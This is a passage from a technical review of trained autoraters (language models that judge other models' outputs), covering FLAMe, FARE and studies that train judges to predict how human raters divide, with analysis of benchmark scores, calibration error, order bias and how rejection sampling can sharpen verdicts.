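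Vu and colleagues made FLAMe-RM by training FLAMe for another 50 steps, with eight examples per step, on an equal mix of four pairwise datasets covering chat, reasoning and safety. FLAMe had already trained on all four datasets. After these 400 examples, FLAMe-RM scored 75.7 on RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, up from FLAMe's 66.2, but it lost FLAMe's lead on ContrSearch. So a little extra training can change an autorater's verdicts substantially, including on tasks the developer wasn't targeting.

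FLAMe-Opt-RM starts again from PaLM-2-24B with a different mixture of tasks. To choose the mixture, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned a partly trained copy of FLAMe on each task separately for up to 3,000 steps, which they call a tail-patch. They rated each task's effect on five RewardBench categories (chat, hard chat, maths, coding and safety) from +2 for a large, stable improvement to −1 for harm. A task whose ratings totalled at least five received a weight of 100,000. Each category that a task particularly helped added 30,000 to its weight, and tasks that met neither condition received 3,000. The two most helpful tasks for each of the three weakest categories received 200,000.

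After 5,000 training steps on this mixture, the model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 86.0 for FLAMe after 30,000 steps. Vu and colleagues report that it needed about 25 times fewer training examples. That figure excludes the search for the mixture, which could take 306,000 steps (3,000 for each of 102 tasks). They note, however, that a developer needs to do the search only once per application and could use a smaller model for it.

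The 87.0 is also not a held-out result, because the mixture weights came from RewardBench scores. Vu and colleagues explain that RewardBench has no separate development set, and that scores on their other tasks correlated too weakly with RewardBench scores to replace one. They argue that FLAMe-Opt-RM did not overfit, since its performance remained robust elsewhere. Their figures support this only in part. On the ten other held-out benchmarks, FLAMe-Opt-RM beats FLAMe on three, ties on one and loses on six, and it averages 63.3 against FLAMe's 65.4. A mixture fitted to RewardBench may also reflect its quirks, such as the tendency of the better answer to be longer in some categories and shorter in others.

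### FARE trains on its own correct verdicts

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce took up the approach in October 2025 with FARE, two autoraters aimed mainly at reasoning. Their 2.5 million examples cover five task types:

- choosing the better of two responses;
- finding the faulty step in a solution;
- checking an answer against a reference answer;
- checking an answer without one;
- rating a response on a scale.

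About 1.4 million examples come from existing datasets, with labels from people and strong models. Xu and colleagues generated the rest. For example, they inserted errors into correct tool calls, and they had twelve models answer questions with known solutions so that a program could mark the answers right or wrong.

Most of these examples have a correct verdict but no written critique to learn from. Copying critiques from a stronger model would train FARE on text unlike its own, and reinforcement learning on millions of examples takes a lot of compute. Xu and colleagues used rejection sampling instead. The current model judges each item four times, writing a critique and a verdict, at a temperature of 0.9 so that the attempts differ. The method randomly keeps one attempt whose verdict matches the label, or drops the item if none does. The model then trains on the kept examples and moves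 on to a new batch.

FARE-20B started from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B and used batches of 250,000 items, which implies about ten rounds. FARE-8B started from the base version of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B and used batches of 50,000. In each round, Xu and colleagues removed the critiques from a fixed share of the kept examples (40 per cent for the 8B model and 60 per cent for the 20B model) so that the models also learned to give a verdict directly. They ordered the kept examples from easy to hard, by how many of the four attempts were correct. Compared with random order, this ordering raised FARE-8B's score for finding faulty steps from 53.4 to 58.0 and made almost no difference to pairwise choices.

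### What the training added

The most informative comparison is between FARE-20B and the model it started from.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20B | FARE-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench (right or wrong answers) | 59.4 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 84.9 |
| ReasoningJudgeBench (varied reasoning) | 50.5 | 57.1 | 58.3 | 79.6 |
| PPE Correctness (right or wrong answers) | 71.7 | 74.4 | 77.8 | 87.0 |
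| RM-Bench (subtle errors, distracting style) | 89.9 | 90.5 | 92.0 | 93.8 |
| When2Call (use of tools) | 61.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench (faulty steps in maths) | 73.9 | 84.4 | 83.5 | 84.6 |

On JudgeBench, ReasoningJudgeBench and When2Call, the judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Training added five points on JudgeBench, but GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at the time, scored another twenty points higher with only a prompt. On ProcessBench, training added more than ten points and brought a 20-billion-parameter model level with GPT-5.

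FARE's gains are largest where its training data resemble the test. The data include preference pairs from the When2Call team and a large set of step-by-step maths solutions. Xu and colleagues searched for overlapping text to keep test items out, but all five of FARE's task types appear in training. Its results therefore show that it can judge new items of a familiar type, whereas FLAMe's held-out benchmarks also test new criteria.

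Scores on fixed pairs can understate what the training adds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, solved 24.7 per cent of a set of hard maths problems. It solved 29.8 per cent when gpt-oss-20B chose among ten of its answers, and 49.9 per cent when FARE-20B did. A perfect chooser would reach 53.5 per cent, which is close to FARE-20B's result. The difference between the two choosers was often small for stronger answering models. On basic Python problems answered by Qwen2.5-72B, the score was 78.3 per cent with FARE-20B and 78.0 per cent with gpt-oss-20B.

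Accuracy on fixed pairs can also overstate how useful an autorater is as a reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained autoraters to choose between short stories, then used them as the reward for training story-writing models. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of a 4B autorater that reasons before its verdict from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent on fixed pairs. The writing model trained with this autorater at first did much better than one trained with the untrained version, reaching a peak rating of 803. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, below the other model's 542. Autoraters that answer without reasoning were less accurate on fixed pairs but led to a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The ratings came from another autorater, a 32B model that agreed with Reddit votes on 79 per cent of human-written pairs,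 so they may not match readers' preferences.

### When tasks help or hurt one another

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, taught an 8B autorater two styles of critique. The broad style covers many criteria briefly, while the deep style solves the problem first and then checks the responses against the solution. Training only on the broad style raised accuracy on matters of preference from 68.2 to 69.3 but lowered it on questions with a correct answer from 72.2 to 70.2. Training only on the deep style had the opposite effect, with 65.9 on preference and 72.8 on correctness. When each kind of task was paired with its own style, both improved, to 70.0 and 73.5.

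The resulting autorater, Mix-GRM, then went through reinforcement learning. It used 30,000 examples in total and averaged 79.4 on five benchmarks, while FARE-8B used 2.5 million and averaged 75.9. An otherwise similar autorater with ordinary critiques reached 76.9 with the same 30,000 examples. The quantity of data therefore can't be the main limit on models of this size. *CE-RM* (2026) supports this, since its 4B pointwise autorater did better overall than larger ones that used much more data.

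In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) studied when training on pairwise examples improves an autorater that will see only one response at a time. For each labelled response, they had one model write a counterpart that answers the same question but should get the opposite label, and had another model check the pair in both orders. They trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of six yes-or-no criteria. The average score (macro-F1, which gives both labels equal weight) was 74.5 before training, 87.9 after training on single responses only and 90.4 after training on both single responses and pairs. Training two models separately and averaging their weights gave 86.6, whereas earlier work on an autorater called Prometheus 2 had found that averaging was better than joint training.

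Their explanation depends on how steeply each loss rises around its minimum. Suppose that, for one parameter, the loss on single responses is lowest at 0 and the loss on pairs is lowest at 1, with equal amounts of data. If both losses are equally steep, joint training settles at 0.5, as averaging would. If the loss on single responses is nine times as steep, joint training settles at 0.1, while averaging still gives 0.5. Joint training can therefore keep what the model learns from single responses and learn from the pairs only where they are more informative. Zangooei and colleagues conjecture that this is likely when the pairs are built from the same items, but not when they are unrelated, like those used to train Prometheus 2. FLAMe and FARE draw their tasks mostly from separate datasets, so adding more such tasks may not bring the same benefit.

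### Trained and prompted autoraters in 2026

Specialised training still helps when the developer has labels for the exact criterion the autorater will apply. The best prompted model that Zangooei and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6 on their six criteria, almost twelve points below their trained 8B models. Part of this advantage comes from learning the cutoffs used to label a particular dataset. GPT 5.6 scored 35.9 on "AI-ness", whether a text reads as if a machine wrote it, while the trained model scored 74.2. GPT 5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash both beat the trained model at judging whether a tool call has the right parameters, which leaves less room for interpretation.

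Specialised autoraters can do poorly when the criterion is new. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) tested them on custom criteria such as harm to a brand. On average, each did worse than Qwen2.5 7B, a general model of similar size, with a basic prompt. ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers, was close to random guessing. These autoraters mostly had narrower training than FLAMe or FARE, but the result shows that training a model on evaluation isn't enough to make it adapt to new criteria. *JudgePanel* (2026) also found that specialised autoraters, including two with 70 billion parameters, did not consistently beat general models on four benchmarks.

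General models have also become good enough for many simple judging tasks. In *SLMJury* (2026), Phi-4, a 14B model not trained as a judge, agreed with the answer key on almost 90 per cent of verdicts across eight benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the prompted models DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 86.4 and 87.2, well above every trained autorater in the table.

The main remaining benefit of training an autorater is better quality for a given model size. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes ReVeR, an autorater built on a 4B model that writes its own scoring criteria and uses tools to check them. It averaged 69.1 on a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 65.8 and 65.6 for two 32B autoraters. Such a model makes sense for a developer who needs millions of verdicts during training or can't send data to an outside company. For a few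 thousand verdicts on a new criterion, a strong general model with a careful prompt is a better starting point.

### Why many tasks might improve calibration, and why they might not

All of these comparisons concern accuracy or agreement with labels. Vu and colleagues report no calibration error for FLAMe, and neither the main results nor the appendices for FARE include one. The FARE appendices do report how often verdicts stay the same when the order of the responses changes, and the Pearson correlation between FARE's ratings and people's. That correlation would be 1 even if every rating were exactly one point higher than people's. Calibration error would not have been hard to measure, since *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports ECE and Brier scores for 14 prompted models on JudgeBench, one of FARE's benchmarks.

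FLAMe's training should, in theory, produce some calibration. When the target is "Yes" or "No", the training loss is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the model minimizes its expected loss when its probability for "Yes" matches the share of "Yes" labels. In the sculpture example, the answer comes before the explanation, so a developer could read this probability directly.

A large collection also helps because the quirks of individual raters average out. Vu and colleagues hoped that size and variety would reduce the influence of poor judgments. But averaging removes only random scatter. If 90 per cent of raters prefer B and every rater presses the wrong button one time in ten, B receives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the votes, and the model will learn 0.82 however many votes it is trained on.

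Several features of this setup work against calibration or discard the model's probabilities. Vu and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0, so it gave the same "Yes" whether the probability of that verdict was 0.55 or 0.95. The tasks use different rating scales, and raters use the same scale differently, so a 4 can be high praise in one dataset and an ordinary mark in another. The model can learn to link each dataset's instructions to how its raters score, but it has no such training data for a new task. It is also unclear whose preferences the model should predict, because the collection pools visitors to a chatbot website, paid annotators and others. Finally, a proper loss trains the model to match the frequencies in the training mixture, and giving one task a weight of 200,000 and another 3,000 changes those frequencies wherever the model cannot tell the tasks apart.

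Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test in *Calibrating LLM Judges*. They compared three general models with J1 autoraters, the same models after reinforcement learning on judging, and asked each to give a confidence with its verdict. The table gives the ECE of each prompted model, followed by that of its J1 version.

| Benchmark | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
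| PPE Correctness | 0.174, 0.213 | 0.131, 0.074 | 0.108, 0.105 |
| PPE Preference | 0.166, 0.188 | 0.121, 0.120 | 0.194, 0.195 |
| JudgeBench | 0.188, 0.263 | 0.145, 0.155 | 0.107, 0.113 |
| RewardBench | 0.038, 0.007 | 0.045, 0.078 | 0.027, 0.043 |

Training lowered the error in four of the twelve comparisons and raised it in eight, often by very little. Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the trained and prompted versions are about equally well calibrated, although their accuracy differs. J1 trains on fewer kinds of task than FLAMe or FARE, so this result may not apply to them, but it doesn't support the idea that a more accurate autorater will also be better calibrated.

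### How rejection sampling can sharpen verdicts

FARE's method adds another risk because it discards an item when all four attempts differ from the label. On divided questions, most of the discarded items have a label that came from the minority. Xu and colleagues did not make the following calculation of the effect.

Take a large group of pairs that look alike to the model. Each has a single label, which is A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent of the time. The model starts out perfectly calibrated and chooses A in 80 per cent of its attempts, independently of the label. An item labelled A survives unless all four attempts say B, and an item labelled B survives unless all four say A:

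P(kept, given label A) = 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

P(kept, given label B) = 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.590

The share of kept examples with verdict A is therefore

(0.8 × 0.998) / (0.8 × 0.998 + 0.2 × 0.590) = 0.87

If the model learns this share exactly, it will choose A in 87 per cent of its attempts on the next batch. The labels on new items still split 80 to 20, but only 42 per cent of the items labelled B are now kept, so A's share of the kept examples rises to 90 per cent. After ten rounds, about as many as FARE-20B had, A's share would be 97 per cent, and the autorater would almost always choose A on questions where one rater in five chooses B.

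The effect depends heavily on the number of attempts per item. With one attempt, the first round alone would raise the majority label's share from 80 to 94 per cent. With sixteen, the share would stay just above 80 per cent, because nearly every minority label would match at least one attempt. Training directly on the labels, as FLAMe does, keeps the share at 80 per cent. Removing the critiques from some of FARE's examples doesn't help, because those examples have passed through the same filter.

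In practice the sharpening would probably be slower than this, because a model doesn't fully match its new examples after one round. It also matters little where labels are objective and the model can work out the answer, as with much of FARE's data on maths, code and tool calls, because there is no minority opinion to lose. On problems too hard for the model, however, the same arithmetic applies to its uncertainty about the right answer. If it can't tell the items apart and A is right in 80 per cent of them, the filter will train it to choose A more than 80 per cent of the time, and repeated runs will make it look surer than it should be.

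Xu and colleagues could check for this with data they already produce. To improve accuracy, they sampled 32 verdicts per pair on PPE Correctness and took the majority. The share of verdicts that agree with the majority is a measure of confidence. Comparing that share with how often the majority is right, before and after training, would show whether the verdicts had sharpened. Radharapu and colleagues made a similar comparison for J1, whose reinforcement learning also rewards verdicts that match the label. On human preferences, the ECE of these vote shares rose from 0.155 to 0.311 for the 8B model but fell slightly for the 70B and 32B models.

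## Experiments that train autoraters to predict how people divide

FLAMe and FARE learn from one verdict per item, and their developers measure how often the autorater picks the labelled answer. In October 2025 Li and colleagues, most of them at Google, instead trained autoraters to predict the preference distribution, which is the share of raters who prefer each response. In theory, a proper reward can teach an autorater this distribution even from single votes. Their experiment tests whether that works in practice with models of ordinary size.

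### A share written as text

The autorater reads a question and two responses, reasons about them if the developer wants, and then estimates the probability that response B is better. It writes the estimate as a number between 0 and 1 inside a pair of tags, and a short program extracts it. Li and colleagues prefer this format to a dedicated output layer, which would not let the model explain its verdict, and to repeated sampling, which requires more than one run.

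*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of prompting models to predict human labels. The models either stated the share of people who would give a label or gave the most likely label ten times. In 95 per cent of 120 matched comparisons, stated shares followed the amount of human disagreement more closely than repeated sampling did, though repeated sampling was usually better at predicting the majority label.

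### Ten labels on 5,000 pairs, or one label on 50,000

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, in two ways, each using 50,000 labels. The pairs of answers come from JudgeLM, a collection of instructions with answers from 11 open models.

In supervised training, the model is trained on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. If seven of the ten labels favour B, the model learns to write 0.7. The loss treats this number as text, so it doesn't penalise an answer of 0.1 more than 0.6 for being further from the target. One variant adds reasoning to the target text. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote this reasoning after being given the share it had to justify.

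Reinforcement learning uses 50,000 pairs with one label each. The model generates 32 answers per pair, and each answer receives a Brier or logarithmic reward based on the probability it states. Under these rewards, a prediction that is slightly off scores higher than one that is far off.

Statistics gives a reason to spread labels thinly. Suppose a developer wants to estimate some average over pairs, such as how strongly raters favour answers that contain an example. With n pairs and m labels on each, the variance of the estimate is

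[Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)/m] / n

For a fixed budget of N = nm labels, this equals [m × Var(p) + average of p(1 − p)]/N, which is smallest at m = 1. If the shares average 0.5 and have a variance of 0.05, the result is 0.25/N with one label per pair and 0.70/N with ten. After the first few labels on a pair, further labels add little new information about that pair.

Reinforcement learning performed better, but the two methods differed in both algorithm and data. Li and colleagues partly separated these effects by running reinforcement learning on the 5,000 pairs with ten labels each. This improved Qwen's agreement and calibration over the untrained model, but less than training on 50,000 pairs with one label each did, so more pairs helped more than cleaner labels when the algorithm was the same.

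### The rival methods

The untrained baselines are the three methods described earlier for getting a probability: a stated confidence, the share of votes over repeated runs, and the model's internal probabilities for the words "A" and "B". Li and colleagues also tried three corrections to those internal probabilities.

Temperature scaling needs labelled cases to fit its divisor, T. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Contextual calibration shows the model an empty case, such as "N/A" in place of the responses, and divides out whatever preference appears. If the model gives B a probability of 0.7 on the empty case, a probability of 0.7 for B on a real case becomes 0.5. Batch calibration does the same with the average probability over a batch of real cases. Neither contextual nor batch calibration needs labels.

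### What training gained

The test set has another 1,000 pairs with ten labels each. Mean squared error (MSE) compares the autorater's number with the share of the ten labels it is meant to predict, and agreement is measured against the majority label. Lower is better for MSE and ECE.

| Method | Gemma MSE | Gemma agreement | Gemma ECE | Qwen MSE | Qwen agreement | Qwen ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
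| Stated confidence | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 | 0.182 | 67.2% | 0.185 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | 0.107 | 78.9% | 0.087 | 0.157 | 72.4% | 0.169 |
| Vote share over 30 runs | 0.122 | 79.2% | 0.137 | 0.184 | 72.5% | 0.208 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 80.7% | 0.129 | 0.178 | 73.8% | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 80.7% | 0.083 | 0.117 | 74.0% | 0.153 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.138 | 77.5% | 0.160 | 0.155 | 76.3% | 0.189 |
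| Batch calibration | 0.115 | 81.0% | 0.126 | 0.180 | 74.0% | 0.213 |
| Supervised | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Supervised with reasoning | 0.103 | 82.1% | 0.111 | 0.103 | 81.2% | 0.110 |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |
| Reinforcement, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 85.5% | 0.114 | 0.119 | 82.4% | 0.147 |

The Brier reward gives the lowest MSE and the highest agreement on both models. Li and colleagues overstate their results when they write that their methods consistently beat the baselines on all metrics. On Gemma, the Brier-trained autorater has a slightly higher ECE (0.088) than temperature scaling (0.083) and stated confidence after reasoning, though differences of 0.005 or less on 1,000 pairs are too small to rank the methods. But temperature scaling also has a lower MSE than the other three trained versions of Gemma,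 by larger margins.

Temperature scaling achieves most of the improvement in MSE without retraining the model. Going from token probabilities to the Brier-trained autorater lowers Gemma's MSE by 0.040, and temperature scaling alone lowers it by 0.032. On Qwen, temperature scaling achieves about two thirds of the improvement. Because it adjusts only one constant, it cannot change a verdict, whereas training raises agreement by 6 points on Gemma and 12 on Qwen.

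The ECE column deserves less weight than the MSE column because the ECE uses majority labels. Sampling noise from the ten votes per pair adds at most 0.025 to an MSE. Subtracting that maximum from Gemma's MSE of 0.076 leaves 0.051, so even Gemma, the best autorater in the table, typically misses the true share by 23 percentage points or more.

Four worked examples in the paper make the misses concrete. The two upper rows are from Gemma and the two lower ones from Qwen.

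| Request | Share preferring B | Supervised with reasoning | Brier reward | Logarithmic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a haiku about spring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| List aspects of polytopes from a text | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| What is an anemone? | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| How to get rid of a neck rash | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

On the rash question, where the vote was evenly split, a report of 0 earns an average logarithmic reward of about −3.45, while 0.5 would earn −0.69. Training had therefore not reached the optimum that the proof describes. The Brier-trained autorater is too sure of B in three of the four cases, which resembles the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec traced to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues used GRPO but do not specify how they computed the advantage, so this is only a possible explanation. A plot of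 stated shares against vote shares would show whether the overconfidence is a pattern, which four chosen examples can't establish.

They attribute the weaker results of the logarithmic reward to its heavy penalties for confident mistakes, which may make training unstable. But the logarithmic reward isn't weaker in every setting. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast real events with five proper scoring rules. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score and the best ranking, but the log-trained model had the lowest calibration error. A developer who cares about calibration should probably try both rewards.

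### Verdicts that survive a swap

Li and colleagues also ran each test pair twice, once in each order. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the same response wins both times. Symmetry deviation is the sum, over the two runs, of the probability the autorater gives to the response shown second, minus 1. Symmetry deviation is zero for an autorater that ignores order and positive for one that favours the second position.

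| Method | Gemma consistency | Gemma average absolute deviation | Qwen consistency | Qwen average absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Contextual calibration | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Reinforcement, Brier reward | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

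Qwen's consistency when the order is swapped rises from 0.65 to 0.90, the largest practical gain in the paper. The paper's claim that training "nearly eliminates" the order effect is an overstatement, because one verdict in ten still changes with the order.

The deviation figures can be misleading, because any method that pulls probabilities towards 0.5 lowers deviation. An autorater that always answered 0.5 would have a deviation of zero. Temperature scaling cuts Gemma's deviation by a third without changing its consistency.

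It is also unclear whether learning the preference distribution reduced the bias. The training data contain every pair twice, once in each order with the label reversed, which directly teaches the model that order is irrelevant. Li and colleagues report no run without the swapped copies, and none that combines them with ordinary majority labels. Supervised training on the same kind of doubled data also raised Qwen to 0.83, which suggests that the copies explain much of the effect.

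### Seven personas in place of raters

The training labels came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash, not from people. The model produced about 110,000 verdicts, each under a persona drawn at random from a set of seven: a technical specialist, a safety advocate, an empathetic communicator, a champion of concision, a seeker of depth, an arts critic and an everyday user. The everyday user is four times as likely to be drawn as any other persona, so it supplies about 40% of the verdicts. All seven personas judge helpfulness and accuracy, described in similar words, and each specialist adds one further concern, such as tone or brevity.

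This design is a sensible test of the theory because the population is fixed, labels are cheap, and the experimenter can draw ten for every test pair. The experiment shows that training on single verdicts can bring an autorater's predictions closer to the share of that population giving each verdict.

It is much weaker evidence about predicting people. The "disagreement" comes from one model's responses to seven instructions, plus the randomness of sampling, and the gain is in agreement with Gemini. A small model that picks up a larger model's preferences would show the same gain. Personas also reproduce human variety poorly. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that persona variables explain only a small fraction of the variance in people's labels, and that language models' judgments understate human disagreement. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion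 Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison across several collections of emotion labels in which models reliably found the most common label but failed to reproduce the distribution of human labels.

Li and colleagues tested their autoraters on human labels using PandaLM, a set of about 1,000 pairs that three people judged independently. The Brier-trained Gemma agreed with the majority on 73.2 per cent of pairs, compared with 66.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 65.1 per cent for JudgeLM-7B, an autorater trained on about 100,000 examples. Its lead almost disappears on the F1 score, which gives equal weight to the verdicts A, B and tie. The Brier-trained Gemma scores 0.622, GPT-4 0.618 and JudgeLM-7B 0.619, while the Brier-trained Qwen scores only 0.556. The comparison omits Gemma and Qwen before training, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from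 training.

PandaLM reports agreement, precision, recall and F1, but not calibration error, which could have been estimated from its three votes per pair. If p is the probability that a rater prefers B, and k of the three raters do, then k(3 − k)/6 is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). Subtracting a third of this estimate from the squared difference between the autorater's reported probability of B and the vote share gives an unbiased estimate of the true squared error. Ties would need separate treatment.

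One smaller test does compare the autoraters' probabilities with human votes, but only on average. On 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, people preferred Gemma 1.0 to Gemma 1.1 in 43 per cent of cases. The trained versions of Qwen predicted between 31 and 37 per cent, while the untrained baselines predicted 60 and 74 per cent. Training reduced the error, but an autorater can match the average and still be wrong about most individual pairs.

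### Training on real votes

Other researchers have trained models on several human labels per item. Their experiments can help show whether learning each label's share of the votes still works better than learning the majority label when the votes come from people.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to match human vote shares with their token probabilities. Their training loss was mostly the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows when the model gives little probability to an option that many raters chose. During training, they also perturbed the vote shares in the direction that most increased the current model's loss, to keep it from fitting noise in a small sample.

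Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, use a method closer to that of Li and colleagues. Their 7B model writes a probability for each label, and they train it with GRPO, rewarding a smaller Jensen–Shannon distance from the human distribution. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained some Bradley–Terry reward models on vote shares and others on majority labels, and tested both kinds on other preference data.

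| Study and test data | Measure (lower is better) | Trained on majority labels | Trained on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | KL divergence | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Chen and colleagues: SummEval (ratings of summaries) | KL divergence | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Chen and colleagues: MT-Bench (preferences between answers) | KL divergence | 0.83 | 0.68 |
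| Wu and colleagues: ChaosNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.477 | 0.181 |
| Wu and colleagues: MSP-Podcast (emotion in speech) | Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.580 | 0.544 |
| Fang and colleagues: PPE Preference, after training on MultiPref | Brier score | 0.295 | 0.236 |
| Fang and colleagues: PPE Preference, after training on HelpSteer3 | Brier score | 0.285 | 0.267 |

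The figures for Chen and colleagues are for Qwen, and those for Fang and colleagues are for a 3B Llama model. The direction of the effect is the same in every row. On ChaosNLI, training on majority labels increased the distance from 0.375 to 0.477, though accuracy rose from 60 to 70 per cent. Training on shares improved both distance and accuracy, with accuracy reaching 77 per cent. The ChaosNLI result, based on 100 human votes per item, is the best evidence that the approach works with human votes.

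Preferences between chatbot answers, which are what most autoraters judge, are a harder case. On MT-Bench the gain is modest, and accuracy rises only from 63.0 to 63.6 per cent. Without the perturbations, training on shares gave a divergence of 0.831, almost the same as the 0.833 for majority labels, probably because some MT-Bench comparisons have a single reviewer. In those comparisons the share is 0 or 1 and carries no more information than the majority label. The perturbations may then help simply by discouraging extreme probabilities. Chen and colleagues did not try temperature scaling, which does that with less computation.

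Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25 on any of the tests Fang and colleagues used. A reward model trained on MultiPref vote shares beat that baseline by 0.014, while one trained on HelpSteer3 vote shares did worse than the baseline. Fang and colleagues' own method, which predicts how much opinions about each response vary as well as its average quality, lowered the HelpSteer3 score to 0.246. On RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is meant to be clearly better, the MultiPref reward model trained on majority labels had higher accuracy and a better Brier score than the one trained on vote shares.

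Ni and colleagues found the same difficulty. They trained two small classifiers, ModernBERT and DeBERTa-V3, on vote shares and measured how well predicted disagreement correlated with real disagreement. For hate speech, DeBERTa's correlation was 0.55, above the 0.46 of the best prompted model without examples. For preferences between chatbot answers in HelpSteer2, the two classifiers' correlations were 0.003 and 0.020, while the best prompted model's was 0.23. HelpSteer2 has only a few votes per item, so its vote shares are noisy, which limits any correlation. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because a prompted model did better on the same data.

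One subset of HelpSteer2 contains only divided pairs, on which at least a third of raters were in the minority. The classifiers' estimates of the share of raters who preferred a given response were off by an average of 0.09 and 0.11 on this subset, compared with 0.18 for the best prompted model. Small errors are easy to achieve there, though, because always answering 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.17.

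On divided items, prompted models trained to reason towards a single correct answer, from the DeepSeek-R1 family, did worse than chat models built on the same base in 82 per cent of comparisons. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped the chat models. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models mostly assumed everyone would apply the labelling guidelines in the same way.

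### Rewards that need many votes

The reward used by Wu and colleagues would fail on the single labels that Li and colleagues rely on. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters choose one of two options and the model sees one vote at a time. The Jensen–Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distances from any prediction to the two possible votes add up to at least 1. The expected distance is therefore smallest, at 0.3, when the model puts all its probability on the majority option rather than 70 per cent. The absolute difference has the same fault. The problem is negligible with 100 votes per item, but the emotion datasets have only 5 to 12 votes per item, which may be one reason for the smaller gains there.

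Wu and colleagues also multiply the reward by the amount of disagreement on each item, so that divided items count for more. Their version of GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards for that item, which cancels the multiplication almost exactly. The main remaining effect is that unanimous items, whose multiplier is zero, drop out of training. The distance was 0.181 with the multiplier and 0.192 without it.

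A different approach is to train several reward models and use the share that prefer a response as the prediction. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a group calibrated if that share equals the share of annotators who prefer the response. In principle, a small group can be enough. If each of k members copied a randomly chosen annotator, the expected squared error would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of annotators who prefer the response. This is at most 1/(4k), so 25 members would keep it to 0.01 or less. In practice, nobody observes an annotator's full preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally hard even when the annotator shares are known.

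Their trained groups had a lower squared error than the best possible single reward model that gives a firm verdict on every pair. That baseline is easy to beat, because on a pair that splits 70 to 30, a firm verdict for the majority has an error of 0.09, more than the 0.04 from an uninformative prediction of 0.5.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. The distribution has several peaks more often on items where human raters disagree more, so it reflects some of their disagreement, but this doesn't establish that it predicts the right share of raters for each score.

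### Calibrating to correctness

Where answers are right or wrong, a developer can avoid the shortage of repeated votes altogether. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, built an autorater for mathematics from a 27B Qwen model by adding an output layer trained to choose among named options. They ask whether a solution's final answer is correct, average the probabilities over both orders of the options, and recalibrate with

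r = σ(a × logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. Both a and b were fitted on 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then kept fixed while the autorater's score served as the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

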